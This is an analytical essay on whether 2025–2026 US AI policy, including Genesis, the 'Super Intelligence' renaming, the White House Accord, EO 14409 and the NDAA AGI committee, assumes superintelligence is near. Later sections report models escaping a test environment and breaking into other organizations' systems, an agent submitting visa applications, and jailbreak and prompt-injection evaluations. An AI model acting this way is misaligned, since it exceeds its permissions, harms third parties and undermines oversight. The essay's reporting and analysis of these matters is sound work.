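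The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money. The government spent most of that in three years, or very roughly $10 billion a year. For fiscal year 2027, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. That amount is less than a twentieth of the wartime rate and about 6 percent of the $8.4 billion that the department's Office of Science received in 2026, a figure given in *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

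In late November 2026 Congress had still not settled the matter, and the department was operating at the previous year's funding levels. "We are limited by funding," Gil told FedScoop. Trump had allowed for this in the order by making six tasks subject to available appropriations, in addition to the standard clause at the end.

Counting everyone's pledges gives a larger total. After a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed $2.5 billion, mostly in compute and access to their models. Together that is $7.5 billion, or at most a quarter of what the bomb cost. Some of the agencies' share may be research they would have paid for anyway.

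Low public spending, however, is weaker evidence than it looks about whether officials expect superintelligence soon. No company was going to build an atomic bomb on its own in 1942, but private companies already pay to build frontier models. An official could therefore believe that superintelligence was three years away and see no need to spend public money on it. The $1.2 billion request is better evidence of how much the White House wanted for AI in science than of how powerful it expected AI to become.

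The staffs differ in kind as well as size. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, many in towns the government had built for the purpose. The Energy Department says Genesis can "draw on" roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff, but they already worked at the laboratories and most will keep doing their existing jobs. The new work goes largely to teams that apply for grants. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that by July 2026 the department had made 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, most of them to small teams in a first phase.

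The comparison fails most completely on secrecy. Most workers on the bomb did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. Genesis has a consortium of about 70 outside organizations, holds public summits and counts scientific publications among its measures of success. Trump also told officials to look for chances to collaborate with scientists abroad. At a consumer electronics show in January 2026, Gil promised results "on an ongoing basis" and said that the department was not "going under a rock" for three years, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*. Genesis does take sensible precautions for laboratories that look after nuclear weapons. The order includes security rules on classified data, exports and the vetting of users, and Gil's teams use AI to attack their own systems and find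 weaknesses.

Genesis also has no single goal, whereas the Manhattan Project existed to produce a bomb before Germany did. Trump asked for at least 20 challenges, and by late 2026 the department had 33, with 297 projects in energy, physics, space, health and national security. When MeriTalk's panel discussed what would count as success, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to name one overriding achievement. Norbert Holtkamp, the director of Fermilab, suggested "Make quantum computing work" when pressed for an ambition that several laboratories could share.

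The Army took over the bomb program in the summer of 1942 and tested a weapon in July 1945, less than three years later, whereas Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor." Still, the department has moved quickly by the standards of civilian government. It showed the platform at its summit in July 2026, about a month before the deadline for a first working version. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video that played after several delays, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a single login for all partners, a gateway to commercial models, and access to simulation tools and laboratory data.

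The department has also awarded grants at a fair pace. The July awards came to $250 million, including $60 million over three years for a project to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply. In October the department gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. The achievements that FedScoop reported at the first anniversary were mostly foundations for later work, such as the platform, the grants, and several hundred datasets cleaned up for use with AI. Twelve months is too soon to expect a major discovery, but the mission so far looks much more like a large, well-run research program than a wartime rush to build one machine.

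### The proposal for an actual AGI project

A year before Genesis, an official body did propose a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. It can only advise. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) made 32 recommendations, which all 12 members backed. The first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

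The commissioners asked for two measures that Genesis does not include. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and money to pay for them. The secretary of defense would give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the highest level in a system that requires suppliers to fill the government's most urgent orders first.

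The recommendation doesn't give a date for AGI, so it doesn't state the superintelligence premise in full. But it fails the removal test in a way that nothing in the Action Plan does, because a crash program to acquire AGI would make little sense if AGI were forty years off or if its first owner gained only a modest lead. One could defend the program as a hedge, because even a small chance of a rival getting AGI first justifies a great effort to prevent it, but a hedge on this scale would still require taking near-term AGI very seriously.

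The commissioners described the program's single goal badly. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, which is the ordinary sense of the term, but added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task," which is superintelligence. The definition therefore leaves unclear whether a machine as good as an average engineer would meet the program's goal.

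The USCC's published reasoning was mostly about being first. The chapter behind the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), argues that the country that leads in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", particularly where the first mover has an advantage. It applies this argument to AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries together. It also found that the United States was already ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total compute.

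Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, explained more of his thinking in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. Asked whether humans might lose control of AGI, he granted that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which doesn't answer whether anyone could control it.

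Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, made a stronger claim, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only in the passages recommending that America race to build it. The Chinese government's best-known AI plan, from 2017, set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but Lovely argued that its targets for the size of the industry suggested ordinary economic growth. He also found careless errors in the report, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

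After Lovely reposted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader called Seth objected that a 2017 document was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted years later. He also thought the errors were irrelevant, since someone can misname a chatbot and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely replied that the Commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI was itself telling.

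Lovely makes the stronger argument about Helberg's claim, which needed evidence and got none in the public report. His reply to Seth goes too far, because the Commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex. The missile gap is also an imperfect parallel, since the commissioners said openly that America was ahead. But Kuiken's account suggests that he proposed the program because he wanted Congress to act as if a surprise were coming, whatever the agencies had found about China. The case for that precaution depends far more on AGI being achievable soon than on what China was doing.

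A year later, AGI no longer topped the Commission's list of recommendations. The introduction to the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* mentions AI only briefly, together with quantum computing, as "over-the-horizon technologies" with military uses. The Commission's first recommendation that year was for a single body to handle economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its main public proposal on technology concerned quantum computing, and the passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) mentions AI in parentheses. The Tribune also notes a classified recommendation on advanced technologies, including AI, so the commissioners may have said more about it in private.

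In March 2026 a Commission working group repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in the glossary of the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), but the paper's argument is about ordinary industrial competition, which a country can be good at without coming close to AGI. The paper claims that China can gain an advantage by using free, open models across its factories and collecting the data they generate. Since that takes less compute than training the largest models, American limits on chips may not stop it.

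Press accounts of the Commission's 2026 annual report are similar in tone. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* describes the report's findings on cyberattacks, propaganda and preparations for an invasion of Taiwan. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) highlights the Chinese military's efforts to get advanced American chips.

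### Could Genesis speed up AI itself?

The best argument for treating Genesis as more than a science program, whatever Trump and Gil call it, is that it would provide several of the things that recursive self-improvement needs. An agent that can form hypotheses, write code, run simulations and interpret results for a fusion laboratory might be able to do the same for machine learning, where experiments run on computers and need no robots. Better chip designs would mean more compute, better software would get more out of each chip, and new reactors and grids would power the chips. Each of these advances would help produce the next generation of AI, which could then improve all of them again.

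Parts of the program fit this description. Trump wrote in the order that Genesis would bring "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so faster progress in AI itself is among the stated aims. Chips are one of the six priority fields. With its project in the October awards, Fermilab aims to cut parts of chip design from months to minutes, and Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write, improve and check software for supercomputers. Gil has described agents that would handle every step of research from the first idea to the analysis of results, and has said all this is "moving faster than people think."

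Fermilab's chips are designed for the extreme cold and intense radiation of physics experiments, not for data centers, although the design methods might carry over. Argonne's software is for scientific computing. The 12 October projects average about $13 million each and also cover geothermal reservoirs, rare earths and crops. The companies that make frontier models are already using them for AI research, with far more money and a much stronger incentive. If recursive self-improvement begins in the next few years, it will most likely begin at those companies, and Genesis will have made a small contribution at most.

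The 7 percent target is also hard to reconcile with an expectation of recursive self-improvement, which would bring much more progress in the last years of the decade than in the first. A planner who expected that would have put AI research among the priority fields, told the laboratories to train their own general model, or asked for the kind of contracts the Commission proposed. Trump did none of these in the order.

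Accounts of Genesis written after September 2026 don't support the argument either. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* describes Executive Order 14363 as a national effort to harness "superintelligence", but Trump wrote "artificial intelligence" in 2025. The new wording appeared only after he changed the government's name for AI.

Genesis might still be useful to someone who takes near-term superintelligence seriously. It gives the government a secure computing platform, vetted staff and working agreements with most of the leading AI companies. If officials came to believe that superintelligence was close, they could use these to start a crash program much sooner than they could from scratch. Some of the people who designed Genesis may have had this in mind. But they could win support from colleagues who had never considered superintelligence, because cheaper reactors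 and better materials were reason enough to back it.

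## "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI since September 2026

The 2025 Action Plan never mentions superintelligence. Fourteen months later, Trump put "Super Intelligence" in the title of Executive Order 14434, and federal agencies now have to use the term. The text of the order gives little support to the idea that the government has adopted the premise that superintelligence is near, though someone who sees the term in a press release could reasonably conclude that it has.

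### The order, section by section

Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints all four sections of the order. In section 1, Trump gave his reasons, writing that American scientists named the field of artificial intelligence seventy years ago and that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" at the time. He wrote that frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence, and that as they improve, they "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence."

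None of the earlier orders comes this close to announcing superintelligence. But Trump was comparing today's systems with what people imagined in the 1950s, not with human abilities. The comparison is also historically doubtful, because the researchers who named the field hoped to build machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence, and current systems have at most only just achieved that.

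The rest of section 1, which is closer in spirit to the Action Plan, says that AI will "amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans do what was previously impossible in science and medicine. In this description, people still make the discoveries. Trump did not predict when machines would surpass people, or say what the government should do if that happened.

In section 2 he told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old words. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order changes very little for now, since it puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, posted a notice that it was updating its language. On the web page for The White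 House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announcing the change, the site menu still listed "Lead the World in AI" as a top priority.

Section 4 contains standard legal clauses. The only expense Trump assigned was the cost of publishing the order, which the White House science office must pay.

For now, section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Trump used the same broad category in January 2025. It covers machines that predict, recommend or decide in pursuit of goals that people set. A legal analysis on Mondaq adds the condition that the output influences "real or virtual environments."

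Suppose a camping shop's website has a program that counts which goods people buy together. Out of 1,000 customers who bought a tent, 400 also bought a sleeping bag and 30 bought a lantern, so the program shows a sleeping bag to the next person who buys a tent. A clerk with a notebook could do the same sums. The program still counts as Super Intelligence because it runs on a machine, the shopkeeper gave it an objective (to sell more camping gear), and its recommendation changes the web page, which is a virtual environment.

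Members of Congress who wanted to ban superintelligence needed a much narrower definition that same month. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, their bill covers AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

### The definition due on 28 November

Trump treated the borrowed definition as temporary. He gave Michael Kratsios, his science and technology assistant, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new one for Congress to enact. Kratsios was to assess whether the proposal should modify, expand or replace the current definition of AI, draft matching changes to other laws, and recommend any further steps the president should take.

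No proposal appears to have been public by 4 December. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not require publication, so Kratsios may have submitted one privately and on time.

Trump asked Kratsios for a definition that reflects "the capabilities described in section 1", which was difficult to write because section 1 mostly contains praise. Its language about amplifying human ingenuity would also fit plenty of other software, including spreadsheets. Kratsios could keep the present scope and change only the name, in which case the camping shop's program would legally count as Super Intelligence. Or he could set a threshold, such as performance above that of human experts across many fields. A threshold would bring the official term closer to the technical one, but existing laws also cover ordinary AI, which would still need a name.

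Arnold & Porter note that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under every law that relies on the current one. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the package could also include federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. The administration already wanted preemption in 2025 for ordinary business reasons.

Only Congress can change the statute, and the administration's party lost control of Congress in November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would probably not pass a definition that mainly served to give AI a more flattering name.

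If Kratsios did propose a threshold above human ability, his text would be better evidence of official thinking than anything in the order. It still would not be a forecast, because a legislature can define something nobody has built, as the sponsors of the ban did.

### The White House Accord

On the day of the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", though nobody can enforce it in court.

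The signatories agreed to four layers of checks, most of whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. (Alignment here means roughly that a model behaves as its developers intend.) It also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways."
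2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The last three layers resemble how a large company checks its accounts. The first is specific to AI. It would matter a great deal if a model could outwit the people who trained it, but there is reason to want it even without such a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, which is reason enough for a president to want controls.

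None of the Accord's four layers sets a capability level at which a company must pause training, a rule that drafters who expected superintelligence would probably have wanted. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories did not agree on a single testing method or on a government-appointed auditor. A company could comply with all four layers whether it was building a superintelligence or never came near one.

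On 3 December, administration officials met representatives of the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the results, which the White House announced.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on models that access systems in unexpected ways |
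| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These deadlines are short, all within about four months of the signing. An official who thought superintelligence was two years away would want to move at least this fast. But a government embarrassed by a summer of hacking incidents would also be in a hurry, and hiring an auditor and convening a committee are not large tasks.

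The officials and companies also discussed cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Officials make this sort of assessment of any newly found software weakness, which suggests that they were judging what AI had done so far more than what it might soon become.

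### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. His post, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, tasked it with coordinating federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence." This goal is very close to the policy he set in January 2025, but with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI."

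Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Force. His three vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) mentions Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is also a member. David Sacks, who signed the Action Plan, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

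Most of what is known about the charter comes from press reports of a copy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will study risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, along with biosecurity. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

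The Force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. The report should therefore be due around 12 February 2027. Its topics are AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation.

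At the first meeting, the leaders divided the work among three committees. Michael took reporting and response, Kupor took critical infrastructure, and Ferguson took law enforcement and responsibility. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* also lists a working group on the Accord, led by Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The Department of Labor will handle effects on jobs and the economy.

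None of the items on this list depends on superintelligence being near. An attack on a water system is dangerous even if a fairly ordinary program helps carry it out. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes Clayton's remit, which includes plans for "responding to SI-enabled threats." Under the definition in section 3, those threats include a fraudster with a voice-cloning program.

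The work on standards for advanced models and a risk report that the Force requested from the president's science advisers could both extend beyond today's AI systems. The report will have a part on "model control and accountability", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The advisers could use that part to ask whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves, or they could limit it to recommendations about today's agents, such as the Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which Stan reports was the Force's first case.

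The way Trump set up the Force suggests that he wanted a quick review. The White House established it for 120 days, and its members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. A government organizing itself around the arrival of superintelligence would have little reason to limit its main coordinating body to four months, although the president could extend the Force and some of its recommendations might last.

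### The Justice Department and the talks with China

The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force. It set the body up in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. As the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains, the group has six functions:

- organizing the department's criminal and civil enforcement
- keeping investigations from colliding
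- recommending enforcement priorities
- serving as the contact for the Super Intelligence Force
- absorbing an earlier AI task force and coordinating the department's own civil lawsuits
- writing guidance on prosecutions and compliance, and advising on legislation

The targets are foreign governments, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. All of these already misuse AI. On the day of the announcement, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging that someone had used generative AI for a large-scale fraud.

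The earlier task force illustrates how little the name conveys. The department created it in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws, after Trump's December 2025 order on the subject. Its cases, staff and reporting duties now belong to a body with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but the new name would not change the substance of a lawsuit over, for example, Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination.

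The administration has also used the new term in its dialogue with China. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Bessent later told CNBC that the two had agreed to always keep humans involved in military decisions made with SI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. It therefore rests on Bessent's account, and nobody has published what "involved" means.

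Such an agreement would be useful with the machines that armies have now. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. He feared that commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and that its mistakes would kill people. If commanders trust their machines too much, a mediocre system could cause that kind of disaster more easily than an excellent one.

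Before the renaming, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding seems to extend the idea to military decisions in general. As Bessent described it, the understanding limits how armies use AI but leaves both countries free to build systems as powerful as they can. Leaders who believed that the first country to get superintelligence could dictate to the other would presumably have wanted to discuss its development too.

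### A better image or an admission?

The Hindustan Times article on the order gives the more familiar explanation, that Trump chose the name to improve public opinion of AI. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Trump signed the order five weeks before the midterm elections. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of that day at the White House as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

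His later conduct fits this explanation. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY." In late November, after a Fox News host kept using the old term, he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new one mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) cautions that a binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and could be challenged on free-speech grounds. He has also renamed things that had not changed. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* lists the Gulf of America, Mount McKinley and, since August 2026, Lake America, which Canadians still call Lake Ontario.

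Trump called "super intelligence" a "far more accurate name" because the technology is "super, not artificial." But an accurate name should apply only to systems that are superintelligent, and Trump applied it to all AI. A market regulator that followed his wishes would have a listed camping shop that uses AI to sell tents tell investors that it uses Super Intelligence.

The other reading, which has some support, is that the order is a first official admission that AI's capabilities are of a new kind. Section 1 makes such a claim, and Trump asked for a legal definition to match it. Within three weeks the government also had an agreement on alignment and a task force interested in model control. The Action Plan had treated control as a subject for a research program, but by October 2026 the vice president and the director of national intelligence were involved.

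But most of the evidence for the admission comes from the Accord and the work of the Force, and very little comes from the name. Officials could have produced the same Accord and given the Force the same tasks while still calling the technology "AI". The admission is also narrower than the superintelligence premise. Officials accepted that existing systems sometimes do dangerous things that nobody intended, and that the government should hear about it quickly. Someone can accept both points and still think that machines better than the best humans in nearly every field are decades away.

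So the first reading explains the name better, while the second is partly right about the institutions. The name's breadth also counts against treating it as a sign of belief. A government that expected superintelligence within a few years would need a word for it in order to write rules about it, watch for it in other countries and explain it to the public, so it would be strange to apply the obvious word to every recommendation system in the country.

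The official name has already made VOA's article on the Shenzhen talks ambiguous. The article uses "SI" to mean ordinary AI, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, uses "superintelligence" in it for a future system a thousand times more capable than humans, which he doubts people could control. The article also quotes Trump saying that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", which sounds as if the country already has it.

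## Security measures and bills that plan for much stronger systems

Defending computer networks, preparing for future wars and telling companies what they may build all take much more effort than changing the government's word for AI, so these measures are better evidence of what officials and lawmakers expect. Each measure could assume that superintelligence is near, hedge against that possibility, or respond to something AI has already done, and the dates help to show which.

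The two sets of events that matter most happened in 2026, so a measure from 2025 can't have been a response to them. In spring 2026, frontier models proved good enough at finding and exploiting software weaknesses to alarm governments. That summer, three companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organizations, and one of Meta's hacked another company.

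| Date | Measure or event | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Senate bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI | Hedge |
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI | Close to the premise in its opening, a hedge in its measures |
| 30 September 2025 | Government evaluation of DeepSeek's models | Ordinary competition |
| 18 December 2025 | Defense act creates the Pentagon committee under another name | Hedge |
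| 9 January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Ordinary competition |
| Spring 2026 | *Frontier models show strong cyber abilities* | |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Response to events |
| July 2026 | *Companies begin to disclose break-ins by their models* | |
| 23–24 September 2026 | Sanders-Casar bills to ban superintelligence | Premise and response to events |
| November 2026 | Plan to audit the use of AI to build AI | Hedge, and partly a response |

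### Executive Order 14409

Most of what Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 is computer security. In the text printed by the Federal Register, he gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to start on these tasks:

- Those responsible for military, intelligence and civilian networks must make defending them a priority.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must help local governments and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, which may include frontier models.
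- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must set up a clearinghouse that finds flaws in software, checks that they are real and coordinates the repairs. AI companies can join if they wish.
- The White House budget office must look for grant money for people developing AI that detects flaws.

Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. The danger he had in mind was a criminal with a powerful tool. The order does not deal with systems that act against their developers' wishes, behavior the companies began to report the following month.

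The agencies had until 1 August to set up the classified cyber tests and the voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and help choose the trusted partners that receive it after the government. No part of the framework is mandatory for developers.

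Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October. Under the framework, it could give the agencies access from 1 September. If they found that the model could break into a program that many hospitals use, the clearinghouse could arrange a repair before criminals got hold of an equally capable model. A month is a sensible period for finding and fixing software flaws, but it would be very little time to decide what to do about a machine that outperformed the best humans in nearly every field.

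The tests also suggest a narrower worry than superintelligence. The agencies must measure only cyber abilities, and Trump did not repeat the instruction in Biden's 2024 memorandum to test for early recursive self-improvement.

The 30-day window comes just before a model leaves the company, which also suggests that the government's concern is strong hacking tools reaching the public. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model that is still under development, but the framework provides for government access only near release. Recursive self-improvement would happen earlier, on models that a developer was using internally. The summer's break-ins also happened earlier, during testing.

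Trump explicitly ruled out using the order's section on frontier models to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. His stated reason, in the order's first sentence, is that America leads in AI partly because it refuses to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the final order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to LatestLY's *US Military Signs AI Deals With OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Others*.

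That remark fits both kinds of race. A president who wanted American firms to keep their markets would dislike licenses because they cause delay, and so would one who thought that superintelligence was two years away and that China must not get it first. But if Trump had expected superintelligence soon and doubted that its makers could control it, he would hardly have made every check on new models optional.

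Other official accounts of the order focus on present dangers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued leadership in innovation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that treats AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector". The order does allow for stronger systems, since Trump wrote of capabilities that will "evolve" and the NSA can raise or lower its threshold as models improve. But models already had the capabilities it guards against when he signed it.

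### Tests, military strategy and intelligence

The NSA's new role leaves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in an odd position. The Action Plan had given the Center the lead on national security tests of frontier models, but Trump did not name it in Executive Order 14409. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, only has to be consulted.

In September 2025 the Center released an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Some tests measured ability in fields such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and others measured how easily an outsider could misuse a model. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which words requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent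 for the American models. The testers also planted hostile instructions in material that models had to read while working as agents. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than agents built on the American models.

These differences are large, and a hospital choosing a model ought to know about them. But they concern the reliability of products already on sale, and the comparison helps American companies win customers. An office that expected superintelligence soon would still have reason to run such tests, to learn how far behind China was, but the results are just as useful to someone who has never thought about superintelligence.

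Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed ahead of caution in the Pentagon's AI strategy, which he issued as a memorandum on 9 January 2026. *The NDAA*, a commentary on the defense authorization act by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), quotes his statement that "speed wins" and his instruction to the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

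"Alignment," like "AI control" in the Action Plan, is a term used by people who worry about superintelligence. But Hegseth's trade-off is easier to defend for ordinary military software. Officers will notice and correct the mistakes of an imperfectly aligned program that plans supply routes, but they might not get the chance with an imperfectly aligned superintelligence. Someone who expected superintelligence soon could accept the trade-off only by judging, as some people do, that a Chinese victory would be worse than losing control of an American machine. It seems more likely that Hegseth was thinking of tools that armies can use now.

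His other statements support this reading. LatestLY reports that in January he told SpaceX employees he would reject any model "that won't allow you to fight wars". By the end of May, the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to help build what officials called an "AI-first fighting force". On 5 June, Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to review their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers also helps if one refuses the government's terms, and the Pentagon had quarreled with Anthropic over a contract in February.

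US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2025 annual threat assessment that China has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China could pursue that goal through exports, standards and military applications without coming close to AGI.

### AGI in the defense act

Congress went further than the Pentagon. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 explicitly requires the Pentagon to prepare for AGI. Congress passes an NDAA each year to set military policy, and lawmakers treat its passage as certain.

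The idea came from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican. On 31 July 2025 he introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Department of Defense. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the compromise defense bill, which negotiators from the two chambers published in December, called the panel the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The committee's duties still included work on AGI. Trump signed the act on 18 December.

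The provision is section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Congress gave the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, and for limiting its risks. This includes systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".
2. Analyze the likely course of the models and technologies "that could enable artificial general intelligence", over several time horizons. The list runs from frontier models and agents to neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain.
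3. Assess where America's adversaries are heading with AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI.
4. Study how advanced or general-purpose AI in the department's networks would affect future commanders.
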